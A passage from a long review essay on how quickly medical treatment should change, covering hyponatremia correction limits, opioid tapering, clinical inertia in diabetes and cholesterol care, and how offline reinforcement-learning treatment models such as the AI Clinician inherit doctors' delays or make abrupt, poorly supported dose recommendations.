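The risk differences for California come from *Faster Sodium Correction Linked to Lower Mortality in Severe Hyponatremia* (Medical Dialogues), and the number of brain injuries comes from *Slower sodium correction is associated with worse outcomes among patients with severe hyponatremia* (Mark, Alavi and Reed, 2025).

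These studies partly overlap. *Severe Hyponatremia Correction, Mortality, and Central Pontine Myelinolysis* (2023), a study of a Boston cohort, supplied 3,274 of the 6,032 patients that See and colleagues pooled. Researchers did not assign patients to fast or slow correction in any of the studies, so the slow group may have died more often for reasons other than the speed of correction.

Slow correction may be a sign of a poor outlook rather than a cause, because the studies record how fast patients' sodium rose, not how fast doctors meant to raise it. Doctors often treat dying patients less aggressively, so their sodium rises slowly. Advanced cancer and liver disease can also make the body hold on to water, which slows the rise whatever the doctor intends. A patient who drank too much water or reacted badly to a drug tends to recover quickly, and their sodium rises quickly too.

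Nagase, Imaizumi and colleagues (2026), in *Key predictors of mortality in profound hyponatremia beyond the correction rate*, found evidence for this explanation in the charts of 546 patients at a Japanese hospital. Of the 99 who died, almost half were receiving comfort care, and for 44 the charts recorded no active attempt to correct the sodium. They died a median of 18 days after diagnosis, when their median sodium was 134, almost normal. The doctors attributed none of the deaths mainly to low sodium. Patients who started with the lowest levels were also the least likely to die. The death rate was 11.6 per cent among those at 110 or below, compared with 20.4 per cent among those between 116 and 120.

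Nagase and colleagues also trained a model to predict deaths, and the speed of correction ranked only 14th of 59 features. That ranking is weaker evidence than the charts, because two treatment features that ranked higher, the type of fluid and how often staff measured sodium, are partly how doctors control the speed. The ranking may therefore attribute some of the effect of speed to those features. The study also cannot rule out that low sodium caused some deaths, because nobody had checked 90 of the 99 patients for brain swelling.

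*Overcorrection of severe hyponatremia, osmotic demyelination syndrome, and mortality* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 362 patients at two Brazilian hospitals. The odds of death were 45 per cent lower among those whose sodium rose faster than the guidelines allow. But Gomes (2026), in *Hyponatremia and the risk of Osmotic Demyelination Syndrome*, reports that the researchers reviewed all 95 deaths and could connect only five to low sodium. Four of those five patients had stayed within the limits. Even if slower treatment caused all four deaths, they would explain only a small part of the difference in mortality.

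The reason for admission can also distort the results. *A Reassessment of Sodium Correction Rates and Hospital Length of Stay* (Gottlieb and Celi, 2024) covered 419 patients at a Boston hospital. Patients with fast correction stayed 2.8 days less than those with moderate correction, but the difference shrank to 1.6 days once the researchers accounted for diagnosis. The confidence interval ran from 4.4 days shorter to 1.3 days longer, so a real benefit remains possible. The study was too small to compare deaths.

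A randomised trial avoids these problems, but the one large trial so far tested a different question. In *A Randomized Trial of Targeted Hyponatremia Correction in Hospitalized Patients*, Refardt and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,173 patients with sodium below 130 mmol/L to routine care or to a specialist team that adjusted their treatment daily. Sodium reached a normal level in 60.4 per cent of the team's patients, compared with 46.2 per cent of those in routine care. Yet 8.0 per cent of patients in each group died within 30 days, and the share who died or returned to hospital hardly differed (20.5 against 21.8 per cent). This suggests that raising sodium does not by itself prevent many deaths in milder cases. The trial provides little evidence about severe hyponatremia, which only 6.2 per cent of the patients had, or about the speed of correction, because the average largest rise in sodium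 was similar in the two groups (10.0 and 8.7 mmol/L).

The evidence that speed causes the brain injury is also incomplete, because there are few cases. Sodium rose by more than 8 mmol/L a day in about half the Swedish patients, and six of the seven injuries were in this group. In the Toronto study, however, seven of the 12 patients with the injury had not had a rapid rise, according to Mohoney's summary. Other conditions also matter. Of the 28 patients for whom See and colleagues had details, 25 had alcohol use disorder, low potassium, liver cirrhosis or a starting sodium below 105. Researchers in the same Californian hospital system studied 23 cases and report in *Osmotic demyelination syndrome in severe hyponatremia* that speed was still linked to the injury after they accounted for established risk factors.

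### Opioids: when the change itself is risky

People who take opioids for months become physically dependent on them. When the dose falls, they can have withdrawal symptoms and more pain. They also lose tolerance, so a dose that was once safe can later kill them. Doctors therefore usually *taper* the dose, reducing it in stages.

*Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids* (Agnoli, Xing and colleagues, 2021) used US insurance records for 113,618 patients who had taken a stable dose of opioids, equivalent to at least 50 milligrams of morphine a day, for a year. The researchers counted a dose reduction of at least 15 per cent as a taper and compared periods after tapers with periods without one.

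| Emergency visits or hospital admissions per 100 patients a year | After a taper | Without a taper |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose or withdrawal | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| Mental health crisis | 7.6 | 3.3 |

Each additional 10 percentage points in a taper's fastest monthly reduction was associated with a 9 per cent higher rate of overdose or withdrawal and an 18 per cent higher rate of mental health crises. If those ratios hold across the range, patients tapered at 40 per cent a month would have about 30 per cent more overdoses or withdrawals and about 64 per cent more mental health crises than patients tapered at 10 per cent a month.

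Confounding is a problem here too. A doctor who discovers that a patient is misusing opioids may cut the dose quickly, and that patient was already at higher risk of overdose. Insurance records rarely show why a taper began or whether the patient agreed to it. The main outcome also combines overdose with withdrawal. A fast taper would likely cause withdrawal, so the effect of speed on overdose alone could be smaller.

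Two later studies dealt with some of these problems. Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, compared the same 19,377 patients before and after tapering, so fixed differences between patients can't explain the results. In the second year after the taper began, overdose or withdrawal was 57 per cent more frequent than before the taper, and mental health crises were 52 per cent more frequent. The harm was therefore not just a brief reaction to a falling dose. However, a new problem, such as a worsening illness, could have led to both the taper and the later crises.

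In *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022) used insurance records to imitate a randomised trial. They counted only overdoses and suicidal acts, and 0.96 per cent of patients on a stable opioid dose had one within 11 months. The risk was 0.15 percentage points higher with a taper and 0.33 points higher with an abrupt stop. The confidence interval for the abrupt stop ran from −0.03 to 0.74 points, so the study could not establish that stopping abruptly was worse than tapering or making no change.

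These studies also raise doubts about whether the dose should have been changed at all. If tapering at any speed adds risk for a stable patient, a slow taper does less harm than a fast one but may still be worse than leaving the dose alone. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors in 2022 to weigh the benefits and risks of continuing treatment before they reduce a dose. For patients who have taken opioids for a year or more, it suggested tapers of about 10 per cent a month or slower. It advised against stopping abruptly unless there are signs of a life-threatening problem, such as an impending overdose.

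### Four things that decide the right speed

The three cases differ in how fast the body adapts, whether doctors can reverse the harm, how soon the harm shows, and how dangerous it is to stay on the current course.

| | Heart failure drugs | Low sodium lasting over 48 hours | Long-term opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the body needs to adapt | Days to weeks | Days | Weeks to months |
| Can doctors reverse the harm? | Usually, by lowering the dose | Often not | Withdrawal yes, a fatal overdose no |
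| When does the harm show? | Mostly within a week or two, in routine tests | After an apparent improvement | Withdrawal within days, overdose sometimes after a year or more |
| Danger of staying | High | High if the brain is swelling, otherwise disputed | Often low for a stable patient, high if an overdose is likely |

How long to wait between steps depends on how far the body has adapted, so patients with the same sodium level can need correction at different speeds. If a patient's sodium fell to 112 within the past day, the brain cells have not finished adapting. Swelling is then the main danger, and Garrett and colleagues recommend a rapid correction. If the level has been at 112 for a week, the same correction could injure the brain. Gottlieb and Celi had no earlier measurements to show how long their patients' sodium had been low. A model trained on such records would have to recommend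 a speed without knowing this duration, the most important factor in the choice.

Checks between steps can replace a fixed limit only if harm shows before the next step and doctors can still undo it. Both conditions usually hold for heart failure drugs, since a blood test a week later can reveal high potassium and the doctor can lower the dose. They hold even better for norepinephrine, because a monitor shows its effect on blood pressure within minutes. When doctors correct low sodium, frequent blood tests show how fast the level is rising but not whether the brain is being injured, so a daily limit is still needed. If the level rises too fast, doctors can lower it again with dilute fluids and desmopressin, a drug that makes the kidneys retain water, but they have to act on the sodium level before any symptoms appear.

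The more dangerous a patient's current state, the more harm a slow change can do. In STRONG-HF, almost a quarter of the patients in usual care died or returned to hospital within six months, so a faster schedule was worthwhile even with many more side effects. A patient who is stable on an opioid may lose little by waiting another month. The danger of the current state can also outweigh the other three factors. For example, a patient with seizures from low sodium needs an immediate rise of about 4 to 6 mmol/L, even though raising sodium too fast could cause permanent brain injury.

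### When a limit outlasts its evidence

A rate limit protects patients from one kind of harm but exposes them to more of another, so it can do more harm than good if the first is rarer than people thought or the second more common. Suppose fast correction of sodium raises the risk of osmotic demyelination from 2 to 8 in 1,000 patients, adding 6 cases. In the Californian study, 56 fewer patients in 1,000 died or had a neurological problem at the medium speed than at the slow one. If only about a tenth of that difference is a real effect of speed, the limit causes roughly as many bad outcomes as it prevents. If none of it is, the limit prevents 6 brain injuries and does little harm.

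The balance also varies between patients. Someone with alcohol use disorder and low potassium has a much higher risk of the injury, and a strict limit may be right for that patient even if it is wrong on average. Gomes argues that because the injury is so severe, even a small increase in risk matters, and supports keeping the current limits until there are trials. *Treatment Guidelines for Hyponatremia: Stay the Course* (2023), written by kidney specialists, takes the same position. *Hyponatremia Correction Rates and Mortality* (Rondon-Berrios and Sterns, 2024) traces the dispute back almost 40 years.

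A limit can last so long partly because people judge the two harms differently. According to a commentary on the medical site Sensible Medicine, doctors tend to see the brain injury as their own fault and a death from slow treatment as the fault of the disease. They therefore have more reason to regret going too fast. A limit that everyone follows also keeps anyone from collecting evidence against it. In the Japanese hospital the median rise was only 4 mmol/L a day and nobody had the brain injury, so Nagase and colleagues could not study how speed affects it.

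Limits can also be applied to patients they were never meant for. Lee, Renjith and colleagues (2025) report in *Association Between Rate of Hypernatremia Correction and Mortality* that doctors often use a similar limit, 8 to 12 mmol/L a day, when lowering high blood sodium, although evidence increasingly favours faster correction. Software could make this worse if a developer programs a limit of 8 mmol/L a day without recording that it is meant for hyponatremia that has lasted more than two days, because the system would then also slow treatment for patients whose brains are swelling.

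Garrett and colleagues call for randomised trials that compare fast and slow correction in patients with and without a high risk of the injury. If 20 per cent of patients in the slow group die or have a neurological problem, a trial would need about 1,400 patients for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 14.4 per cent in the fast group, the difference in the Californian study. That is fewer than Refardt and colleagues recruited. Detecting a rise in brain injuries from 2 to 8 in 1,000 would take about 4,300 patients.

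## Medical evidence on changing treatment too late

In long-term illness, much of the delay in changing treatment comes before anyone decides to change it. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and type 2 diabetes can do damage for years without symptoms, so neither the patient nor the doctor feels pressure to act. In *Clinical inertia* (2001), Phillips, Branch and colleagues defined this problem as "failure of health care providers to initiate or intensify therapy when indicated". Many authors now use *therapeutic inertia* for failure to change drug treatment and *clinical inertia* for a wider set of problems that includes missed diagnoses.

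### How the definition changes the rate

*Why haven't I changed that*, written for Australian family doctors, explains that measuring clinical inertia requires choosing a treatment goal, a change that counts as a response, and a period in which that change should happen. Researchers make these choices differently, and their results vary widely. *Clinical Inertia in the Management of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Almigbal, Alzarah and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies and found rates of inertia from 18.1 per cent in Spain to 85.8 per cent in the United States.

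Diabetes treatment usually aims for a target level of HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months, and many guidelines set the target below 7 per cent. *Complementary Yet Distinct Roles of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and SGLT2 Inhibitors* cites figures for patients whose blood sugar was too high on a single drug. Of those with HbA1c above 7.0 per cent, 38 per cent had received no stronger treatment within six months, compared with 31 per cent of those above 7.5 and 28 per cent of those above 8.0. Measured inertia among the same doctors is therefore higher when the goal is stricter. Vatri, Faggiano and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Inertia in Lipid-Lowering Treatment*, point out that the measured rate of inertia can rise as soon as a new guideline lowers the cholesterol target, because some patients who met the old target miss the new one.

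The amount of inertia a study finds also depends on the unit it counts. *Analysis of Therapeutic Inertia and Race and Ethnicity*, which uses data from a large blood pressure trial, counts every visit at which the patient's pressure was at or above the goal and the doctor did not strengthen the treatment. If a patient is above the goal at four visits in a year and the doctor adds a drug only at the last one, three visits count as inertia. A study that records only whether the treatment changed during the year would count none.

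Definitions used for cholesterol include the following. *Clinical inertia in cardiovascular risk management* (Abellán Alemán, Sánchez-Rubio Lezcano and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the 90-day figure, and Vatri and colleagues' review is the source of the others.

| Patients | What counted as inertia | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Koreans who had a blocked heart artery opened | No prescription for a high-intensity statin | 64.1% |
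| Italians with cardiovascular disease and cholesterol above target | No change proposed | 51.4% |
| Spaniards with heart disease and abnormal cholesterol | A visit with cholesterol above target and no change in drugs | 43% of visits |
| Spaniards at high cardiovascular risk with cholesterol above target | No change in drugs within 90 days | 38.2% |

A recorded change in treatment may still be too small. Vatri and colleagues describe a patient whose LDL cholesterol was 68 milligrams per decilitre, against a target of 55. Doubling the statin dose would lower it by only about 6 per cent, to 64, while adding a second drug, ezetimibe, would lower it by about 25 per cent, to 51. A measure that records only whether treatment changed would count both as a response. In the Italian group, only 42 per cent of the changes were large enough to reach the target, so about one patient in five received an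 adequate change.

A 2018 review, cited in *Complementary Yet Distinct Roles of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and SGLT2 Inhibitors*, found that doctors took more than a year on average to strengthen diabetes treatment after a high HbA1c result, with a range from 0.3 to 7.2 years. Doctors act sooner when the result is worse, but the delay can still be long. In one study that Almigbal and colleagues reviewed, the median delay was 17.1 months for an HbA1c between 8.0 and 9.9 per cent and still 10.1 months for one above 10 per cent.

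### Why treatment stays the same

Phillips and colleagues named three causes: doctors overestimate how good their care is, they find "soft" reasons to put off a change, and their training and practices are not organised around reaching targets. Vatri and colleagues add fear of side effects and the habit of renewing a prescription without checking the latest results. Patients may fear side effects or injections, misunderstand the treatment, or not want more tablets. Health systems contribute through high costs, gaps in insurance and poor communication between departments.

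Reviews often attribute 50 per cent of clinical inertia to doctors, 30 per cent to patients and 20 per cent to health systems. *Clinical inertia in the treatment of heart failure* (Verhestraeten, Heggermont and Maris, 2020) traces these figures to a conceptual model, so they should not be read as measurements.

Some doctors defend leaving treatment alone. In interviews about heart failure for *Barriers and Enablers to Guideline-Directed Prescribing for Heart Failure*, six participants preferred not to change the treatment of stable patients. One explained that a side effect from a new drug can make the patient and family lose trust in the doctor, and added, "It is called patient safety." This preference may partly be status quo bias, but lost trust is also a real drawback of changing treatment, since a patient who no longer trusts the doctor may refuse the next change.

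### Delay and heart disease in diabetes

Paul, Klein and colleagues (2015), in *Delay in treatment intensification increases the risks of cardiovascular events*, used British general practice records to follow 105,477 people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes for a median of 5.3 years. They counted treatment as intensified when a doctor added insulin or a second drug to the first. In 23,101 patients, HbA1c stayed at 7 per cent or above for the first two years. Doctors intensified treatment within those two years for 47 per cent of these patients, and at no point during the study for 26 per cent.

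The researchers then compared rates of heart attack, heart failure and stroke. The table gives the results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 1.62 means a rate 62 per cent higher than in the comparison group, whose HbA1c was below the threshold and whose doctors intensified treatment within a year.

| | HbA1c 7% or above, treated within a year | HbA1c 7% or above, treated later | HbA1c 7.5% or above, treated within a year | HbA1c 7.5% or above, treated later |
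|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.32 | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.52 |
| Heart failure | 1.23 | 1.64 | 1.37 | 1.58 |
| Stroke | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Any of these | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.50 |

The study's best-known result, a rate 62 per cent above the comparison group, combines the effects of high blood sugar and delay. Patients with high blood sugar who were treated promptly had a rate 24 per cent above that group. Dividing 1.62 by 1.24 gives 1.31, so delay itself was associated with a rate about 31 per cent higher. At the 7.5 per cent threshold, the same calculation gives 13 per cent, and for stroke it shows no difference. If delay caused the harm, one would expect it to matter at least as much in patients with higher blood sugar.

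Paul and colleagues acknowledge that an observational study can't prove cause and effect. Doctors were less likely to intensify treatment for patients who were over 70 or already had cardiovascular disease, and these patients are more likely to have a heart attack whatever their treatment. The analysis adjusted for both factors, but not for income or for whether patients took their tablets. The records also lacked reliable doses, so a doctor who raised the dose of the first drug appeared to have done nothing.

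The timing of the count could also exaggerate the effect. Paul and colleagues counted events from the day treatment was intensified and adjusted for age at diagnosis. Patients who waited longer were therefore older and had lived with diabetes for longer when the count began.

Randomised trials suggest a smaller effect. Paul and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of four trials in which tighter control of blood sugar reduced major cardiovascular events by 9 per cent but did not reduce deaths. Most of those patients had had diabetes for years, though, and a long follow-up of newly diagnosed patients found fewer heart attacks and deaths after early intensive treatment. Long delays in early diabetes probably do some harm, but probably much less than the 62 per cent figure suggests. The study's affiliations include Novo Nordisk, which sells insulin and other diabetes drugs and so gains from earlier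 intensification.

### When inertia protects patients

Dario Giugliano and Katherine Esposito argued the opposite in *Clinical inertia as a clinical safeguard*, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2011. Krakoff and Kronish, in *Guidelines, Inertia and Judgment*, summarise their argument that inertia may protect some patients when overzealous guidelines call for treatment that definitive trials have not yet tested. Krakoff and Kronish connect this argument to the blood pressure part of the ACCORD trial, but its blood sugar part is a starker example.

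The ACCORD trial randomly assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to intensive treatment, which aimed for an HbA1c below 6 per cent, or standard treatment, which aimed for 7.0 to 7.9 per cent. The intensive group reached 6.4 per cent and the standard group 7.5 per cent. According to *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk*, 257 patients died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, and the researchers stopped this part of the trial about two years early. Each group had about 5,100 patients, so there was roughly one additional death for every 95 patients who received intensive treatment.

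By the 7 per cent HbA1c threshold that Paul and colleagues used, a typical patient in the standard group was undertreated, yet that group had fewer deaths than the intensive group. The trial shows that an optimum estimated from observational evidence, which links lower blood sugar to less heart disease, can be worse than the current course. It doesn't show that 7.5 is better than 7, because the intensive group was aiming for less than 6. It also doesn't justify leaving a patient at 9, since doctors in the standard group intensified treatment when HbA1c reached 8.

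It is still unclear why more patients died under intensive treatment. One possible cause is severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in blood sugar. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* reports that it affected 16.2 per cent of the intensive group and 5.1 per cent of the standard group. But *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes* reports that, among patients who had such an episode, the death rate was higher in the standard group. Hypoglycaemia may still have contributed to the extra deaths, because patients who have a severe episode even under gentle treatment may be unusually frail, and three times as many patients in the intensive group had one.

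Another possible cause of the excess deaths was the speed of treatment, because the intensive group's treatment aimed to lower blood sugar quickly. Matthew Riddle and colleagues examined this in 2010 using the trial's data. The fall in HbA1c during the first year predicted death less well than the average level during treatment did. The intensive group's risk appeared to exceed the standard group's only among patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7 per cent. The excess deaths therefore seem to have occurred mainly among people whose blood sugar stayed high despite intensive treatment, rather than among those who reached a low level quickly. However, that comparison was not randomised. Patients who don't respond to treatment may be sicker to begin with, or their doctors may keep adding drugs in pursuit of a goal they can't reach.

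Later researchers have questioned whether intensive treatment caused the harm. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* adjusts for patients who switched treatment during ACCORD and concludes that intensive treatment protected them. Unlike the original comparison, this adjustment depends on assumptions about why patients switched. Other trials also had milder results. In the similar ADVANCE trial, the intensive group reached the same HbA1c of 6.4 per cent and had 7 per cent fewer deaths, a difference that could be due to chance. Its patients started at a median HbA1c of 7.2 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent in ACCORD, so they needed a smaller reduction.

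### Telling justified waiting from neglect

A study by Crowley and colleagues, which Krakoff and Kronish discuss, removed many of the usual excuses for leaving treatment unchanged. The doctors agreed on blood pressure goals in advance, received repeated home readings, and made their decisions outside busy clinic hours. They still made no change nearly 60 per cent of the time, most often because they considered a pressure slightly above the goal acceptable. Most patients who stayed on the same treatment had no later alert that called for stronger treatment, so waiting had usually been reasonable. The evidence is limited because only two doctors made the decisions and the patients' average pressure was already at the goal.

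Waiting can work when a patient's blood pressure is near the goal, because readings vary by chance. Suppose the goal is a systolic pressure below 130, and a patient's true average is 128 with a standard deviation of 8 between readings. About 40 per cent of single readings will be above 130, although the patient needs no additional drug. If another patient's true average is 150, almost every reading will be too high. A second measurement is therefore useful for the first patient but would mostly delay treatment for the second.

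Abellán Alemán and colleagues found a similar contrast between conditions. They followed 711 Spanish patients with high blood pressure, blood sugar or cholesterol for 90 days. Blood pressure fell by about as much in patients who stayed on the same drugs as in those whose doctors changed them, but LDL cholesterol fell by 15.5 milligrams per decilitre less in patients who stayed on the same drugs. The blood pressure result could be due to first readings that were high partly by chance, or to the study's monthly checks and reminders to take tablets.

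Vatri and colleagues use the term *appropriate inertia* for cases with a good reason to wait, such as a drug the patient can't tolerate, a short life expectancy or the patient's informed choice. The reason is more convincing if the doctor writes it down and sets a date to check again. Waiting can be sound after one borderline reading but is closer to neglect after the fourth high reading in a year. The acceptable wait also depends on how fast harm builds up, which happens over years in diabetes and within minutes in septic shock.

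Records often omit the information needed to make this distinction. Verhestraeten and colleagues note that in insurance claims, a patient who stopped or reduced a drug because of side effects can look like a case of inertia. A doctor who considered a change and rejected it leaves the same prescription record as one who never looked at the result.

### What a model learns from delayed treatment

A model that stays close to recorded practice also repeats the delays in that practice. Suppose doctors see a patient every three months and, when blood sugar is too high, intensify treatment at 10 per cent of visits. A model that imitates them will intensify treatment, on average, at the tenth visit, more than two years after the first. Using a KL penalty for departing from the doctors' policy instead shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. With the same reward and penalty as in the earlier fixed-anchor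 example, the probability of intensifying at each visit rises only to 23 per cent, and the average patient still waits until the fourth or fifth visit. Reducing the penalty to a quarter of that size would raise the probability to 86 per cent, but would also restrain the model less where its estimates are wrong.

Rules based on the number of cases behave differently. SPIBB, for example, copies doctors only where an action has too few recorded cases. Among the 23,101 patients with persistently high blood sugar in Paul and colleagues' study, thousands received stronger treatment within two years and thousands did not. Both choices have plenty of recorded cases, so such a rule would let the model choose stronger treatment every time if its estimated value were higher.

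Those values may be misleading, though. In the whole British group, 5.5 per cent of patients whose treatment was never intensified suffered a cardiovascular event, compared with 8.4 per cent of those whose treatment was intensified. This is probably because doctors add drugs when the disease is worse. If a model trained on these records adjusts poorly for severity, it could rate waiting as safer and recommend longer delays than those doctors allowed.

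In *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose a method that learns more from some clinicians than from others. It gives each clinician a capability score κ, based on patients' outcomes, and weights that clinician's records by exp(2.5κ). They tested it on synthetic patients treated by three invented types of clinician. Half the patients had the type that was slow to intensify treatment. For diabetes, the records of the highest-scoring type counted about 270 times as much as those of the slow type. The table shows the share of simulated diabetes patients whose blood sugar came under control. The clinicians themselves achieved 27 per cent.

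| | Reward for each milestone | Reward only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| All records count equally | 16% | Not tested |
| Records weighted by capability | 17% | 42% |

Singh and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the weighting. But with the same reward, weighting added only one percentage point, and for high blood pressure the share under control fell from 14 to 12 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs. The large gain appeared only when the reward changed too, and without results for the new reward alone, it is unclear which change produced the gain. The scores would also be less reliable with real patients, because a doctor with a few dozen patients can have good results by luck.

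### Treating a stall as a reason for review

The same paper also proposes a way to notice delay while it is happening. A patient is in a *stall* if progress takes much longer than the treatment should need. Singh and colleagues define three kinds:

- The patient has not reached a first milestone in time. For high blood pressure this is a fall of 15 millimetres of mercury, with a suggested limit of 8 weeks. For diabetes it is a fall of one percentage point in HbA1c, with a limit of 16 weeks.
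- The patient reached the first milestone but has not reached the next one in time.
- The patient's condition was under control but has been out of control again for longer than a set recovery period.

After a stall, the system would contact the patient, book appointments and arrange tests on its own. It would refer decisions about drugs to a clinician at higher priority. The rule thus limits how long the current course can go unexamined, without requiring any change.

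Singh and colleagues have not tested the stall rule, even in simulation, and leave testing to future use with patients. The proposal comes from a company, Altitude, and the rule's thresholds are starting suggestions based on how quickly treatments usually work.

Those thresholds would sometimes flag the wrong patients. Someone whose pressure falls from 140 to 131 has missed the 15-point milestone and counts as stalled, although the doctors in Crowley and colleagues' study would often have waited then. Someone who goes from 180 to 165 has met the milestone and gets more time, despite being far from the goal. Singh and colleagues' claim that in a stall "a status-quo policy is by definition the wrong policy" is too strong, because the patient may not be taking the tablets, in which case a higher dose won't help, or may have a good reason to stay on the present treatment. A review can discover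 this, whereas an automatic increase would not.

Reviews also need someone with time to carry them out. In the randomised trial *Remote Blood Pressure Monitoring With Social Support for Patients With Hypertension*, patients measured their blood pressure at home, and high readings triggered alerts to their doctors or, in a later phase, to a team of nurses. Blood pressure control did not improve significantly over four months. The researchers suggest that the alerts may have overburdened the doctors and that the trial may have been too short.

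The proposed rule flags undertreatment but not overtreatment. Vatri and colleagues use the term *reverse inertia* for failure to reduce or stop a treatment that no longer helps. Singh and colleagues' basic definition of diabetes control is an HbA1c below 7 per cent, with no lower limit, although they allow adjustments for frailty and the risk of hypoglycaemia. Without such an adjustment, a patient whose doctors had lowered HbA1c below 6 per cent, the goal for ACCORD's intensive group, would count as a success and would not be reviewed.

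## What an abrupt recommendation reveals about the model

A jump in a model's recommendation can mean that the patient needs a very different treatment, or that the model has reached a case it handles badly. The size of the jump doesn't show which, but a few checks can narrow down the cause.

### Six causes of a jump

Suppose a patient is on 0.10 micrograms of norepinephrine, the dose the model recommended four hours ago, and the model now recommends 0.50. The table lists six possible causes of the change and a test for each.

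| Cause | What has happened | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Real change in the patient | Blood pressure has collapsed, for example | A repeat measurement confirms the change, and entering the earlier readings brings back the earlier recommendation |
| Data error | A sensor slipped, or the record omits a drug | A repeat measurement or a look at the pump contradicts the input, and correcting it removes the jump |
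| Out-of-distribution state | Hardly any recorded patients resemble this one | Even the most similar recorded patients are very different, whatever treatment they received |
| Low support | Many recorded patients are similar, but few received 0.50 | The number of similar patients is high overall but low for the recommended dose |
| Nearly equal scores | A trivial change reversed the order of 0.10 and 0.50 | The gap between the two scores is smaller than their margin of error, and retraining from a different random start often reverses it |
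| Boundary between discrete states | A small change moved the patient into another group | Changing a reading by less than its measurement error removes the jump, although each group has a clear best dose |

The boundaries between groups matter for models like the AI Clinician, which assigns every patient to the most similar of 750 groups. Suppose one group has an average blood pressure of 60 and a best dose of 0.50, and another, otherwise identical, has an average of 70 and a best dose of 0.10. A patient at 64.9 gets 0.50 and a patient at 65.1 gets 0.10, so a difference too small to measure reliably changes the dose fivefold.

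Data errors can involve treatments as well as measurements. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) warn in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that when treatment data are missing, the record shows less treatment than the patient received. This distorts the estimated value of each dose during training. It could also make a patient whose blood pressure depends on a vasopressor appear stable without it when the model is in use.

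An abrupt recommendation can have several causes at once. A patient whose blood pressure collapses has really changed, but may also now be unlike most patients in the records, so confirming the collapse doesn't show that the new dose is well supported.

### How much a jump reveals

Bayes' rule shows how far a jump should raise the suspicion that a case is unfamiliar, meaning that the records contain few similar patients or few who received the recommended treatment. Suppose 10 per cent of cases are unfamiliar, and the model jumps in 60 per cent of unfamiliar cases and 5 per cent of familiar ones. Then

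P(unfamiliar | jump) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.105 = 0.57

A jump raises the chance that the case is unfamiliar from 10 to 57 per cent. But it is weaker evidence of unfamiliarity if the patient's condition has also changed sharply, because a good model should then often recommend something very different. Suppose one patient in ten has changed sharply, and among these patients the model jumps in 40 per cent of familiar cases and 70 per cent of unfamiliar ones. The table applies these assumptions to 10,000 recommendations, keeping the overall jump rates at 60 per cent for unfamiliar cases and 5 per cent for familiar ones.

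| Patient's condition | Jumps in unfamiliar cases | Jumps in familiar cases | Chance that a jump means an unfamiliar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 530 of 900 | 90 of 8,100 | 85% |
| Changed sharply | 70 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 16% |
| All patients | 600 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 57% |

The same jump is strong evidence that a case is unfamiliar if the patient has been steady, but weak evidence if the patient has just deteriorated. The 16 per cent figure is probably too low, because it assumes that sharp changes are equally common in familiar and unfamiliar cases. If 300 of the 1,000 unfamiliar patients had changed sharply instead of 100, and the jump rates among changed patients had stayed the same, the figure would be 37 per cent.

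### A dose based on six patients

In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), Ji, Oberst and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for recommendations far more aggressive than what doctors did. In 15 states, the model recommended a treatment that doctors had given at most 1 per cent of the time.

In one of these states, patients' readings were mostly normal. The doctors' most common choice, made about a quarter of the time, was no vasopressor and only 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep an intravenous line open. The model recommended 848 millilitres of fluid and 0.13 micrograms of vasopressor. This state appeared 632 times in the training records, and doctors had chosen the model's treatment in six of those cases.

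All six of those patients survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92 per cent) who received the most common treatment, so the rare treatment looked better. But if its true survival rate were also 92 per cent, there would be a 60 per cent chance of all six surviving. Six cases is only one more than the AI Clinician's minimum of five.

Ji and colleagues then examined the 100 states where doctors had chosen the model's treatment least often. These states made up about a quarter of the training data. The recommended treatment averaged 6.4 recorded cases, compared with 154.5 for the doctors' most common choice. In 99 of these states the doctors' most common choice included no vasopressor, but the model recommended one in 87 states and a large dose in 49.

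Noise could explain much of this preference for vasopressors. Of the AI Clinician's 25 possible treatments, 20 include a vasopressor and 10 include a large dose. Choosing at random would therefore give a vasopressor in about 80 of the 100 states and a large dose in about 40. This comparison is rough, because the model could choose only treatments with at least five cases. Ji and colleagues conclude only that high doses "may be linked to small sample sizes".

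They also used the model to simulate what would happen to patients if they were treated as it recommended, and compared the results with the medical records. One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and her doctors had already greatly reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors. The model recommended restarting both at larger doses. In two of five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor. Another patient had advanced lung cancer and died of respiratory failure, which fluids and vasopressors were very unlikely to prevent. In all five of his simulations, he survived.

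Implausible predictions like these were common. Among simulated patients who survived, 52.8 per cent were still on a vasopressor when they left intensive care, compared with 4.9 per cent in the training records. How the researchers prepared the data may partly explain this. They cut off each record after 20 steps and treated patients still in intensive care as if their stay had ended there. They also kept only the highest dose in each four-hour block, so a patient who stopped the drug early in the last block appears to have left still on it.

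### Different versions of the same model

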